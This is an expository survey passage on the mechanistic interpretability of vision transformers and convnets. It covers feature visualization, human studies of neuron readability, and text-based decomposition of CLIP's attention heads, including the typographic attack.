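On ImageNet, better training and more data have improved accuracy more than attention has. The DeiT recipe raised the Base ViT's accuracy by about five points, and a similar recipe raised ResNet-50's by almost three. Pre-training on JFT-300M raised ViT-L/16's by more than ten. Comparisons of attention with convolution that kept other things roughly equal found smaller differences, some in favor of each. Computing a quarter of the channels with attention raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.3 points, but computing all of them that way lowered it by 2.5. The convolutional ConvNeXt beat the attention-based Swin by less than one point.

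These contributions can't just be added together, because a training recipe helps some networks more than others. A ViT has less built-in structure, so it has more to gain from augmentation and extra data. In that sense attention made it worthwhile to collect hundreds of millions of images, though the NFNet results suggest that convnets would have benefited too if more people had tried training them on that much data.

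Attention has practical advantages that ImageNet doesn't measure. Smith and colleagues themselves point out that a ViT lets developers use similar components for images and text. It is also easy to hide part of an image from a ViT, since each patch is a separate token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues corrupted half of the patch embeddings, mostly by replacing them with a blank token, and trained a ViT-B/16 without labels to predict the average colour of each corrupted patch. After fine-tuning, the model scored 79.9% on ImageNet, two points more than without pre-training and four less than after pre-training with labels. Later methods of this kind were far more effective.

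Developers' switch to attention matters more for interpretability than the dispute over accuracy. Two networks with the same accuracy may also work quite differently inside, and researchers can only find out by comparing their internal representations.

### Image encoders since 2025

Image models now often serve as encoders, which turn a picture into vectors for another program to use. The best-known encoders of 2025 are vision transformers (ViTs). In August, Meta released DINOv3, a ViT with about 7 billion parameters trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. In February, Google released SigLIP 2, a family of ViTs with up to about a billion parameters, trained mainly to match images with their captions, as CLIP was.

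Open language models that accept images use the same type of encoder. Google's Gemma 3 has a SigLIP encoder of about 400 million parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL has its own ViT, which restricts attention to local windows in all but four layers, much as Swin does. In both models, a small connecting network turns the encoder's output into additional tokens for the language model. Companies publish much less about the encoders of their strongest closed models.

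Convolution is still used mainly where computation is limited or images are large. A ViT with 16-pixel patches cuts a 1,024×1,024 image into 4,096 patches, so each full attention head computes nearly 17 million weights. Apple's FastVLM, a 2025 model that answers questions about images, avoids this with a hybrid encoder that uses convolutional stages to shrink the grid before attention begins. The language model receives only 256 tokens for an image of that size. Meta trained ConvNeXt models to imitate the large DINOv3, for use where a ViT requires too much computation.

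Some older additions to convnets are also still in use. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) builds on the channel-weighting block of 2017. Even a standard ViT contains one convolution, because cutting an image into 16×16 patches and multiplying each by the same matrix is equivalent to a convolution with a 16×16 window that moves in steps of 16 pixels.

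## Reading single neurons in vision transformers

The oldest way to study the inside of a convnet is to find out what makes each neuron respond. The circuits work on InceptionV1 began this way. A ViT also has neurons, in its MLP blocks, and it computes many other values that could be studied the same way, such as the entries of its queries and keys. The method works on only some of these neurons and values.

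### Feature visualization

An analyst can start with the photographs that activate a neuron most, but each photograph shows many things. If the top photographs all contain birds, the neuron may respond to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Feature visualization is meant to resolve this ambiguity by constructing an image. Starting from random noise, a program calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts every pixel to raise the activation, and repeats, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Feature Visualization* (2017) popularised the technique with pictures for every channel of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet).

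Without further restrictions, this process usually produces fine-grained static that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing. Researchers therefore add regularisation, which here means anything that steers the search towards natural-looking images. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, developed a version for ViTs. For neuron i in layer l, they look for the image

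x* = argmax_x Σ_k [ Σ_p f_{l,i,p}(a_k(x)) − λ · TV(a_k(x)) ]

Here f_{l,i,p} is the neuron's activation at patch p, so the inner sum is high when the image activates the neuron at every patch. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and subtracting it discourages speckle. Each a_k is a random alteration that shifts the image by up to 32 pixels, changes its colours and adds noise. These alterations prevent patterns that need every pixel to have exactly the right value from working. The program takes 400 steps, with eight altered copies at each step, and the noise falls to zero by the end.

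The regularisation also affects how the picture looks. The picture for a neuron that responds to gravel, for example, may look smooth only because the penalty favours smooth images. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore show each picture next to the photographs that activate the neuron most.

### How whole layers compare

Before anyone had readable pictures from a ViT's neurons, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared entire layers. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose X contains a layer's activations for m images, with one row per image. The product K = XXᵀ is then an m × m table whose entry for images i and j is large if the layer responds to them in similar ways. Another layer, in the same network or a different one, gives a second table L. After centring both tables, CKA measures their agreement:

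CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

Up to a constant, HSIC multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products. If two layers produce the same pattern of similarities between images, their CKA is 1, even when they have different numbers of neurons.

Raghu and colleagues applied this to two ResNets and four ViTs, most of them trained on JFT-300M. In the ResNets, the early layers resembled one another, as did the late layers, but early and late layers had much less in common. The ViT layers were far more uniformly similar, and even the lowest and highest were fairly alike. The lower half of a ResNet corresponded to roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, and the upper half to about the next third. The top third of the ViT did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet, probably because those layers work mainly on the class token.

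Part of the difference comes from the reach of attention. Across 5,000 images, Raghu and colleagues confirmed that the lowest layers mix short-range and long-range heads, while the highest layers have only long-range ones. To test whether reach affects what a layer represents, they compared the output of subsets of first-layer heads with early ResNet layers. The short-range heads matched best, and similarity fell steadily as average attention distance grew. When they trained the larger ViTs on ImageNet alone, the early layers didn't develop short-range heads and the models were much less accurate. This supports the idea that a ViT needs a lot of data to learn the local processing built into a convnet, although the experiment doesn't show that the missing heads caused the lower accuracy.

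Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, explain much of the uniformity. Raghu and colleagues divided the size of the vector arriving through the skip connection by the size of what the block adds, and found that this ratio was higher in ViTs than in ResNets throughout. In the first half of the ViT, the class token passed through nearly unchanged while the blocks altered the patch tokens substantially. In the second half this reversed. When the researchers trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, layers before that block no longer resembled layers after it, and accuracy fell by about four points if the block was in the middle.

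CKA doesn't show whether a ViT's neurons are readable, because rotating a layer's activations leaves the score unchanged. Two layers can therefore score 1 even if every neuron in the first is a mixture of all the neurons in the second. Raghu and colleagues list CKA's reduction of the comparison to a single number as a limitation and expect finer methods to reveal more.

### Where visualization works in a ViT

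Ghiasi and colleagues first tried to visualize the entries of the queries, keys and values in ViT-B/16. They mostly got high-frequency patterns, and the pictures from early layers looked much like those from deep ones. They then applied the same procedure to neurons inside the MLP blocks, taking each activation just after the non-linear function. This gave recognizable pictures, and they repeated it on 38 variants, including DeiT and Swin.

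Ghiasi and colleagues explain the contrast by width. The queries, keys and values have 768 entries each, while the MLP block expands to 3,072 neurons and has more room to keep features apart. Width may be part of the reason, but the argument that Elhage and colleagues made about the residual stream applies here too. Applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys leaves their dot products unchanged, and the head's output matrix can undo any rotation of the values, so no single entry has a special role. If this argument is right, widening the keys wouldn't make their entries readable. The experiments by Ghiasi and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because the MLP layer is both wider and non-linear.

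Within the MLP blocks, the pictures follow the same order as in convnets. Early neurons respond to edges and textures, later ones to parts of objects, and the last ones to whole objects. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which gives neurons verbal labels instead of pictures, reports a similar order, with colours and patterns dominating the early layers and objects the late ones. A limited field of view can't explain this order, because every ViT neuron can receive information from the whole image. Simple features may have to come first because the network builds complex ones out of them.

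Neuron activity also shows where a feature appears in the image. One neuron in the fifth layer appears to detect gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a stony road, it is active at the patches that show stones and inactive at those that show the lizard. Neurons behave this way in every layer but the last, where activity spreads almost evenly over the image. To test this spread, Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier normally applied to the class token and applied it to single patch tokens, without retraining. It was right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the intact model. They also kept the class token out of the first eleven layers and inserted a constant one before the twelfth. Accuracy was still 78.61%, so most of the information reaches the class token in the last layer.

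This partly contradicts Raghu and colleagues, who found that patch tokens in the final block still matched their own part of the image best and were poor predictors of the image's class. Raghu and colleagues trained new classifiers on ViT-B/32 with only ten images per class, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues reused a ViT-B/16's existing classifier. A token can also carry information about both its own patch and the image's class, but that doesn't explain why the classification results differ.

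The visualizations had more detailed backgrounds for ViTs than for convnets, which suggested a difference between the models. To investigate, Ghiasi and colleagues covered either the object or its surroundings and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the model's top five guesses.

| Visible part | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
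| Background only | 31.6% | 33.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Object only | 95.6% | 96.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| Whole image | 99.2% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 98.9% |

The ViTs classified images more accurately than the ResNets when either the object or the background was masked. They also lost much less accuracy when the researchers blurred away fine texture. But these differences may not be due to architecture alone, because the ViT-B/16 was probably trained on far more images than a standard ResNet-50. It scores 84.2% top-1, close to what Dosovitskiy and colleagues got after pre-training on ImageNet-21k and well above the 77.9% they got from ImageNet alone. The masks were also rectangles, so some background remained around each object even when the background was masked.

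### Testing the pictures on people

A picture can look meaningful and still give a wrong idea of what a neuron does. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested this on a convnet by asking people to predict which of two new images would activate a neuron more. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images as a guide, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with photographs that strongly activate the neuron.

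Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to nine models. Four are convnets that differ in size or shape: InceptionV1, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201. Three others are ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. The last two, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, were trained as CLIP was, on 400 million pairs of images and captions. In the ViTs, Zimmermann and colleagues tested only MLP neurons, following Ghiasi and colleagues.

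In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron, nine that activate it least, and two new photographs, one from each end of its range. The participant had to choose which photograph belonged with the strongly activating set. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 neurons, of which 76,000 responses passed checks that participants were paying attention.

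When guided by photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Models with more parameters or more training images did not score higher. ConvNeXt and the ViT scored below InceptionV1, the oldest model in the test, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect gaps of about ten points, so it could have missed a smaller effect of architecture. Scores varied much more between neurons of the same model than between models.

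The 80% also overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on both ordinary and CLIP-trained ResNet-50s with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply when people were guided by photographs, and almost to chance when they were guided by synthetic pictures. People may recognise what a neuron responds to most strongly and still be unable to predict its ordinary behaviour. That behaviour matters more for a circuit, because a neuron passes on moderate activations as well as extreme ones.

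Zimmermann and colleagues left out synthetic pictures for the ViTs. The standard procedure produced incoherent images. The method of Ghiasi and colleagues produced clear ones, but only because of the added noise. When Zimmermann and colleagues reduced or removed the noise, the pictures became unintelligible. They considered the method close to a random search for images that happen to activate the neuron. That may be too harsh, since the method still follows gradients and the noise is gone by the last step. But a picture that depends this much on one setting needs independent support. Ghiasi and colleagues offer matching photographs, and Borowski and colleagues had found such photographs more informative than synthetic pictures.

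Another doubt about feature visualization applies to every architecture. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) showed that the visualizations can mislead. The optimised image is very different from any photograph, so a network may process it differently from the images it normally receives.

Newer methods therefore keep the search closer to natural images. MACO, introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), splits an image into waves of different frequencies, fixes the strength of each wave, and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. The paper reports readable pictures from large modern networks. *VITAL* (2025), however, describes MACO's pictures of whole classes as highly repetitive and reports that most methods struggle on ViTs and ConvNeXt. VITAL's own method, which matches the statistics of real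 images, produces clearer pictures but still struggles with complex spatial arrangements. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also reports success with one framework for the intermediate layers of both convnets and ViTs.

Better-looking pictures aren't necessarily better explanations, and few of these methods have been through a test like the one by Zimmermann and colleagues. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a small blind study in which four people and two AI models rated a new method above MACO. The raters judged how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared meaning, but didn't have to predict activations. The pictures came from sparse-autoencoder features, not neurons.

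### Neurons that recur in different networks

If a ViT neuron and a ResNet neuron respond to the same places in the same images, we can learn something about both without drawing a picture of either. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search for such pairs across ResNet-50s, two ViTs and several GANs (image generators). The method generates 1,600 images with a GAN, feeds them to the other models, and resizes all activation maps to the same size. It then correlates every neuron in the GAN with every neuron in another model, over all images and positions. Two neurons match only if each is among the other's five most correlated neurons.

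A given set of models and images typically yielded about 50 shared concepts, including contours, colours and parts of objects such as heads and hands. Olah and colleagues had found recurring features only among convnets, so this extends the evidence for universality to attention. The evidence covers only a small part of each network, though, since ViT-B/16 alone has 36,864 MLP neurons.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They matched neurons in diffusion transformers, which generate images, with neurons in ViTs from three families: DINOv2, Pixio and OpenCLIP. The models had 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The number of matches grew as N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, ten times as many neurons give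 about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had hardly any matches and showed no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for space. Suppose the feature of rank r has importance r^(−β), with β > 1, and let s_r measure how well the best neuron for that feature isolates it from others. They assume that training maximises

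Σ_r r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ_r s_r ≤ κN

The logarithm gives diminishing returns for isolating an already clean feature, and κN is a total budget that grows with the network. The solution is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to rank r₀, and zero for the rest, which stay mixed. Substituting this into the budget shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N. The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. If the model is right, a larger network isolates its most important features better, while the number of mixed features keeps growing.

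To check this, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for samples of OpenCLIP neurons and asked whether each neuron had a single coherent meaning. In larger models, GPT-5.4 found such a meaning in a higher proportion of the shared neurons and a lower proportion of the others. Because an AI model made these judgments from only the strongest activations, the result doesn't show that people could predict how the neurons behave on other images. But it may explain why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no benefit from scale. They drew neurons at random, and an average over both groups can stay flat when the proportion rises in one and falls in the other. The two studies cover different ranges of model size, so this explanation is a guess.

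### What makes a ViT neuron hard to read

ConvNeXt has no attention, but its neurons are hard to interpret in much the same way as a ViT's. Both models scored below InceptionV1 in the human test, and most visualization methods work poorly on both. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measured how consistently two programs label a neuron when the sample of test images changes. With CLIP-Dissect, a neuron's most common label came up 66.9% of the time in ResNet-50, 51.2% in ViT-B/16 and 53.7% in ConvNeXt-B. With NetDissect, labels were most stable in the ViT and least stable in ConvNeXt. Neither ranking suggests that attention is what makes neurons hard to label. ConvNeXt and ViTs share a training recipe, coarse patches at the input and fewer non-linear functions than a ResNet, and any of these could matter. No study has varied them one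 at a time and measured how readable the neurons are.

The choice of unit has a clearer effect. Within a single trained ViT, the same procedure produced readable pictures from MLP neurons and noise from queries, keys and values, so neither the architecture as a whole nor the training objective can explain that difference. The choice of unit also complicates comparisons between models. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies an automatic readability score to VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two ViTs, but for the ViTs it scores the entries of the class token. These belong to the residual stream, where there is less reason to expect each entry to have a single meaning than there is for neurons in an MLP block. MLP neurons aren't ideal units either, because they can be polysemantic.

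Training also affects how easy neurons are to read. With synthetic pictures, people predicted the responses of neurons in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 much better than those in the ordinary ResNet-50. In both CLIP-trained models, the convnet and the ViT, later layers were markedly easier to read than early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Ghiasi and colleagues also found neurons in a CLIP-trained ViT that respond to themes such as death or music, which ViTs trained as classifiers lacked. CLIP training changes both the objective and the data, so we can't tell from these comparisons which is responsible.

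Attention limits the method in another way. An analyst has to go through the attention heads to trace where an MLP neuron's input came from, and Ghiasi and colleagues could not interpret the individual entries of the heads' queries, keys and values.

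## Reading attention heads in CLIP's image encoders

Researchers can study an attention head by what it adds to the model's output, even if the entries of its queries, keys and values are unreadable. CLIP suits this approach because it places images and sentences in the same vector space, so they can compare a head's contribution with a sentence. OpenAI also trained CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, a pure ViT and a hybrid of convolution and attention, on the same data and task.

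### Two kinds of encoder for one task

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, and training compares the two by cosine similarity, which is their dot product after both are scaled to length one. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises each image's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions. CLIP can then classify a photograph by encoding sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the one most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. With it, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training photographs.

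Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three ViTs as CLIP's image encoders. The ViTs follow the standard design closely, but the ResNets end differently. An ordinary ResNet averages its final grid over all positions. In a step called attention pooling, CLIP's ResNets use that average as the query of a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of the grid. Both kinds of encoder use only a linear map to reach the shared image-text space. Radford and colleagues saw no difference in training efficiency with a non-linear map, and the linear version later proved much easier to decompose.

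### Multimodal neurons and the typographic attack

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied the hybrid encoders. Several of the researchers had worked on InceptionV1, and the team used the same two tools, feature visualization and the photographs that activate a neuron most. OpenAI reported that many techniques from a decade of research on convnets applied directly. This was to be expected because the neurons they studied are in the last convolutional layer, before any attention takes place.

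The researchers could readily interpret most of these neurons in one of the models, RN50x4. They were surprised by how abstract the neurons were. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. Others respond to regions of the world, emotions, famous people, art styles or the number of objects in a picture. Goh and colleagues called these neurons multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond to both a person's face and their written name.

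Unlike polysemantic neurons, multimodal neurons respond to things that share a theme, although the analyst decides what counts as a theme. OpenAI listed a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. A classifier built on such neurons could pass on these associations without anyone noticing.

Two findings limit what this approach can explain. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, found that some neurons behave differently at medium activations than at strong ones. This fits the drop in scores that Zimmermann and colleagues later found with less extreme images. The team also failed to find a neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken there. They suspected that the model stores this information as a direction across many neurons or in some more complex form.

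The typographic attack came out of the same project. Alec Radford had noticed that CLIP was learning to read. When the team found that it used written words to classify images, he proposed adding misleading words to pictures. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and dollar signs placed over a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The attack also works with handwriting. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a photograph of an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note, which CLIP classified as an iPod.

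Multimodal neurons offer a simple explanation. If one neuron responds to both an object and its written name, everything after it receives the same signal from either. In the hybrid, only attention pooling comes after these neurons. A ViT has attention in every layer, so applying the explanation there requires finding out which parts respond to text.

### Writing a ViT's embedding as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked on the ViT encoders. They began with the class token's final state, which the residual stream makes a sum of separate terms. CLIP multiplies this state by a matrix P to get the image's embedding, and because P is linear it can be applied to each term separately:

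M(I) = P z⁰ + Σ_l P · Attn_l + Σ_l P · MLP_l

Here z⁰ is the class token's starting vector, and Attn_l and MLP_l are what the two blocks of layer l add to the class token. Each attention term is itself a sum over heads and over the tokens they read from. The contribution of token i through head h in layer l is

c_{i,l,h} = α_i · P W_O W_V z_i

where α_i is the attention weight from the class token to token i, z_i is that token's vector when it enters the layer, and W_O W_V is the head's output-value part, which is fixed after training. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads, 256 patches and a class token, so the attention terms break down into 384 × 257 = 98,688 vectors. Each has as many entries as a sentence's embedding. Adding them up over tokens gives the contribution of one head, and adding them up over layers and heads gives the contribution of one image position.

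This is direct logit attribution with sentences in place of a fixed list of classes. The normalisation before P complicates it by subtracting the vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues record these two numbers when they run the model on an image, then treat them as constants. The sum is therefore exact for that image, though the scale of every term depends on all the others.

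To find out which terms matter, they replaced some with their averages over ImageNet and measured zero-shot accuracy. They used versions of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a public dataset. Replacing all the MLP terms at once lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14 and by about three points in the smaller ViT-B/16. Replacing the attention terms also made little difference, except in the last four layers, where it made accuracy collapse. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) also found that the attention terms mainly determine how well an image matches a sentence.

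The experiment changes only the final sum. The early layers and the MLP blocks still run normally and supply the late heads with their input. The result therefore shows that the late heads contribute most of the output directly, but not that CLIP could do without the early layers and the MLP blocks. It also doesn't show where the late heads' information comes from.

### Labelling heads with text

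ViT-L/14 has 64 heads in its last four layers. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled them with an algorithm called TextSpan, which looks for sentences that account for how a head's contribution varies from image to image. It starts with the head's contributions to many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences, which the researchers obtained from ChatGPT. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the dot product of every sentence's embedding with the head's contribution for every image.
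2. Choose the sentence whose dot products vary most across the images. A sentence that scores the same for every image reveals nothing about what the head distinguishes.
3. Remove the direction of that sentence from the head's contributions and from the remaining sentences, so that the next choice has to account for something new.

Some heads get sentences that clearly belong together. Gandelsman and colleagues named the role of each by hand.

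| Head in ViT-L/14 | Role | Some of its first descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | a charcoal gray color; sepia-toned photograph |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | a semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval |
| Layer 22, head 2 | Locations | cozy home interior; urban subway station |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | image with six subjects; an image of the number 10 |
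| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | a photo with the letter V; a photo with the letter F |

The counting head responds to a picture of six people as well as to a written number, much like the multimodal neurons in the hybrid. Head 8 in layer 22 seems to respond only to text, so it is an obvious candidate for what makes the typographic attack work. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites another report of heads in late layers that read letters, and describes a way to suppress the circuits responsible for the attack.

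Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels by keeping only the part of each head's contribution that lies along its chosen sentences. With 60 sentences per head, and everything outside the last four attention layers replaced by its average, the model still scored 72.77%. This is weak evidence for the labels, because ViT-L's stream has 1,024 dimensions shared among 16 heads, so each head can write in only 64 dimensions. Sixty sentences would nearly fill that space even if they described the head badly. Stronger evidence is that sentences from ChatGPT beat both common English words and random directions at every set size tested, starting with ten per head.

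Many heads have no clear role. For example, the first five descriptions for head 10 in layer 20 include ones of a bowl, a laptop and a "reflective ocean view". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may represent nothing coherent, that the pool of candidate descriptions may lack the right one, or that the head may make sense only together with others. Their method can't distinguish these cases. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that even for the clear heads, the algorithm returns a list of sentences, and someone still has to name what they have in common.

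*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) used ChatGPT to label the heads, with five hand-labelled heads as examples, and compared six CLIP models. Heads were less entangled in the two ViT-L/14 models, which scored about 0.35 for entanglement, than in the four smaller models, which scored between 0.44 and 0.54. This suggests that heads specialise more in larger models, though six models is a small sample and the score depends on ChatGPT's labels.

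### Removing cues and locating objects

If the roles are real, removing a head should remove the corresponding information. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto water and land backgrounds. Models tend to mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird because they rely on the background. The researchers took every head they had labelled as dealing with places and replaced its contribution with its average, without retraining the model. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handled worst. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

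| Model | Location heads removed | Best of five random removals | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

In ViT-L/14, removing random heads produced up to ten of the 25 points, so the labels account for about 15. The gain over random removal was only five or six points in the other two models, where the labels may be less accurate or the background information more spread out. The method also requires someone to know in advance that the background is misleading.

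Other researchers have since used the decomposition to look for social bias. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies it to all 384 heads of a ViT-L/14, and *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) finds the heads to correct by contrasting groups of images, which avoids interpreting sentences by hand. Removing heads can help even when there is no known cue to remove. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) tested the heads of a CLIP model one at a time and removed several that seemed to hurt performance. The model's score for finding the image that matches a text rose from 81.1 to 82.6 on held-out images.

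Adding up the contributions at each image position gives a map of which parts of the image support a sentence. For one photograph of Paris, the output of a head associated with places pointed mostly in the direction of "Photo taken in Paris, France", and it came from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower. Gandelsman and colleagues applied a threshold to such maps to outline objects, and tested the results on 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines. The method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for GradCAM, the best of the older methods on this measure. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses the same patch contributions as descriptions of local parts of an image.

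In these maps, "position i" means token i as it enters a late layer, after about twenty rounds of attention have mixed in information from other patches. A bright spot therefore doesn't prove that the evidence was in the pixels beneath it, although the maps' good outlines suggest that most of what a token passes on still concerns its own patch.

### Following neurons through later heads

The direct effects of MLP neurons in a ViT are close to constant, so the head-by-head method has almost nothing to report about them. Ablating a neuron measures its total effect, but other neurons often make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, chose a middle course. They counted only what reaches the output from a neuron by passing through exactly one later attention layer. For a neuron in layer l, this second-order effect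 is

φ(I) = Σ_{l′>l} Σ_h Σ_i [ p_i · α_i ] · [ P W_O W_V w ]

Here p_i is the neuron's activation at token i, w is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream when active, and α_i, W_O and W_V belong to head h of the later layer l′. The first bracket depends on the image, while the second contains only trained weights. This recovers some of what made InceptionV1 readable, because the neuron contributes a fixed vector through each later head, and attention determines only how much of it arrives.

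In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, the largest second-order effects came from neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the heads that contribute most of the output. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images. Its effects passed through many heads but lay mostly along one direction in the image-text space. Keeping only that direction, plus a constant, hardly lowered accuracy.

The researchers compared this with the total effect by averaging out all the neurons in a layer. Accuracy fell to 29.6% when they averaged out only the second-order effects of layer 9, but only to 52.3% when they averaged the activations themselves and let the rest of the model respond. Gandelsman and colleagues take the difference as a sign of self-repair and as an advantage of their method. However, the lower figure comes from a situation that never occurs in the running model, because the later layers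 would react to the change. It shows how much of the normal output comes through the second-order effects, while the higher figure shows how much the model depends on them.

Since each neuron's direction lies in the image-text space, the researchers could describe it as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings. Many neurons were polysemantic, including one that pushes the image representation towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet" (a car). These descriptions allowed a more demanding test than looking at the images that activate a neuron most. To make CLIP confuse two classes, the researchers collected words that the relevant neurons associate with the wrong class, had a language model write scenes containing them, and had an image generator draw the scenes. Of 100 dog pictures made this way, CLIP classified 22.7 on average as deer, compared with 6.3 when the words were based on total effects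 and 0.3 when they came from random neurons. For the other four pairs of classes, the method succeeded between 5 and 8 times in 100. The descriptions therefore contain real information about the model's errors but predict them only occasionally.

The second-order formula treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out a neuron's influence on which tokens later heads attend to. It also leaves out the neuron's effect on later neurons. A full account of a ViT would need to include many more such paths, and their number grows quickly with depth.

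### Models without a text encoder

The work described so far depends on CLIP's shared space. Most image models have no text encoder, so their heads' contributions can't be compared directly with sentences. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends the approach to DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT, a hybrid that combines convolution blocks with attention. Its program works backwards through the model's calculations from the output, splitting each linear step into its parts and stopping at any non-linear step. This handles Swin's windows and merged patches without a new derivation, but it doesn't split MaxViT's convolution blocks.

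They then trained a separate linear map f_i for each component's contribution c_i, so that the translated contributions add up to CLIP's embedding z of the same image. Training minimises

1 − cos( Σ_i f_i(c_i), z ) + λ Σ_i ‖ f_iᵀ f_i − I ‖

The first part rewards agreement with CLIP. The second keeps each map close to a rotation, which changes the direction of vectors but not their length. This is meant to keep a component that mostly encodes shape from appearing to encode texture after translation.

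The translation is rough. DeiT is a classifier with a vector for each ImageNet class, so Balasubramanian and colleagues could also label its components without CLIP and compare the two sets of labels. On average, 18.5% of a component's ten labels matched, compared with 8% when they used a single unrestricted map for all components. This measure is strict because it gives no credit for near misses, but individual labels obtained through the translation are still weak evidence.

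In the same work, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that components have less distinct roles outside CLIP. When they removed layers starting from the last, CLIP and DINOv2 lost all their accuracy within a few layers. Models trained on ImageNet lost all of theirs only after more than half their layers were gone, which suggests that many of those layers repeat the same information. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so a model doesn't need captions to concentrate its output in late layers. In Swin and MaxViT, no single component responded strongly to any of the properties tested, though groups of components did. The researchers therefore rank components by how relevant they are to a given property instead of assigning each one a role.

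Ranking the components was enough to repeat the Waterbirds experiment. Removing the ten components most specific to location raised accuracy on the worst group in all six models, including MaxViT (from 77.7% to 81.4%) and DINO (from 80.0% to 91.1%). In a CLIP ViT-B/16, it rose from 50.7% to 74.4%. Gandelsman and colleagues had achieved a smaller gain by hand in a model of that size, but this experiment used a cleaned-up version of the dataset. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) also reports specialised heads in models that generate text, including some that take images as input.

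### Neurons and heads in the hybrid encoder

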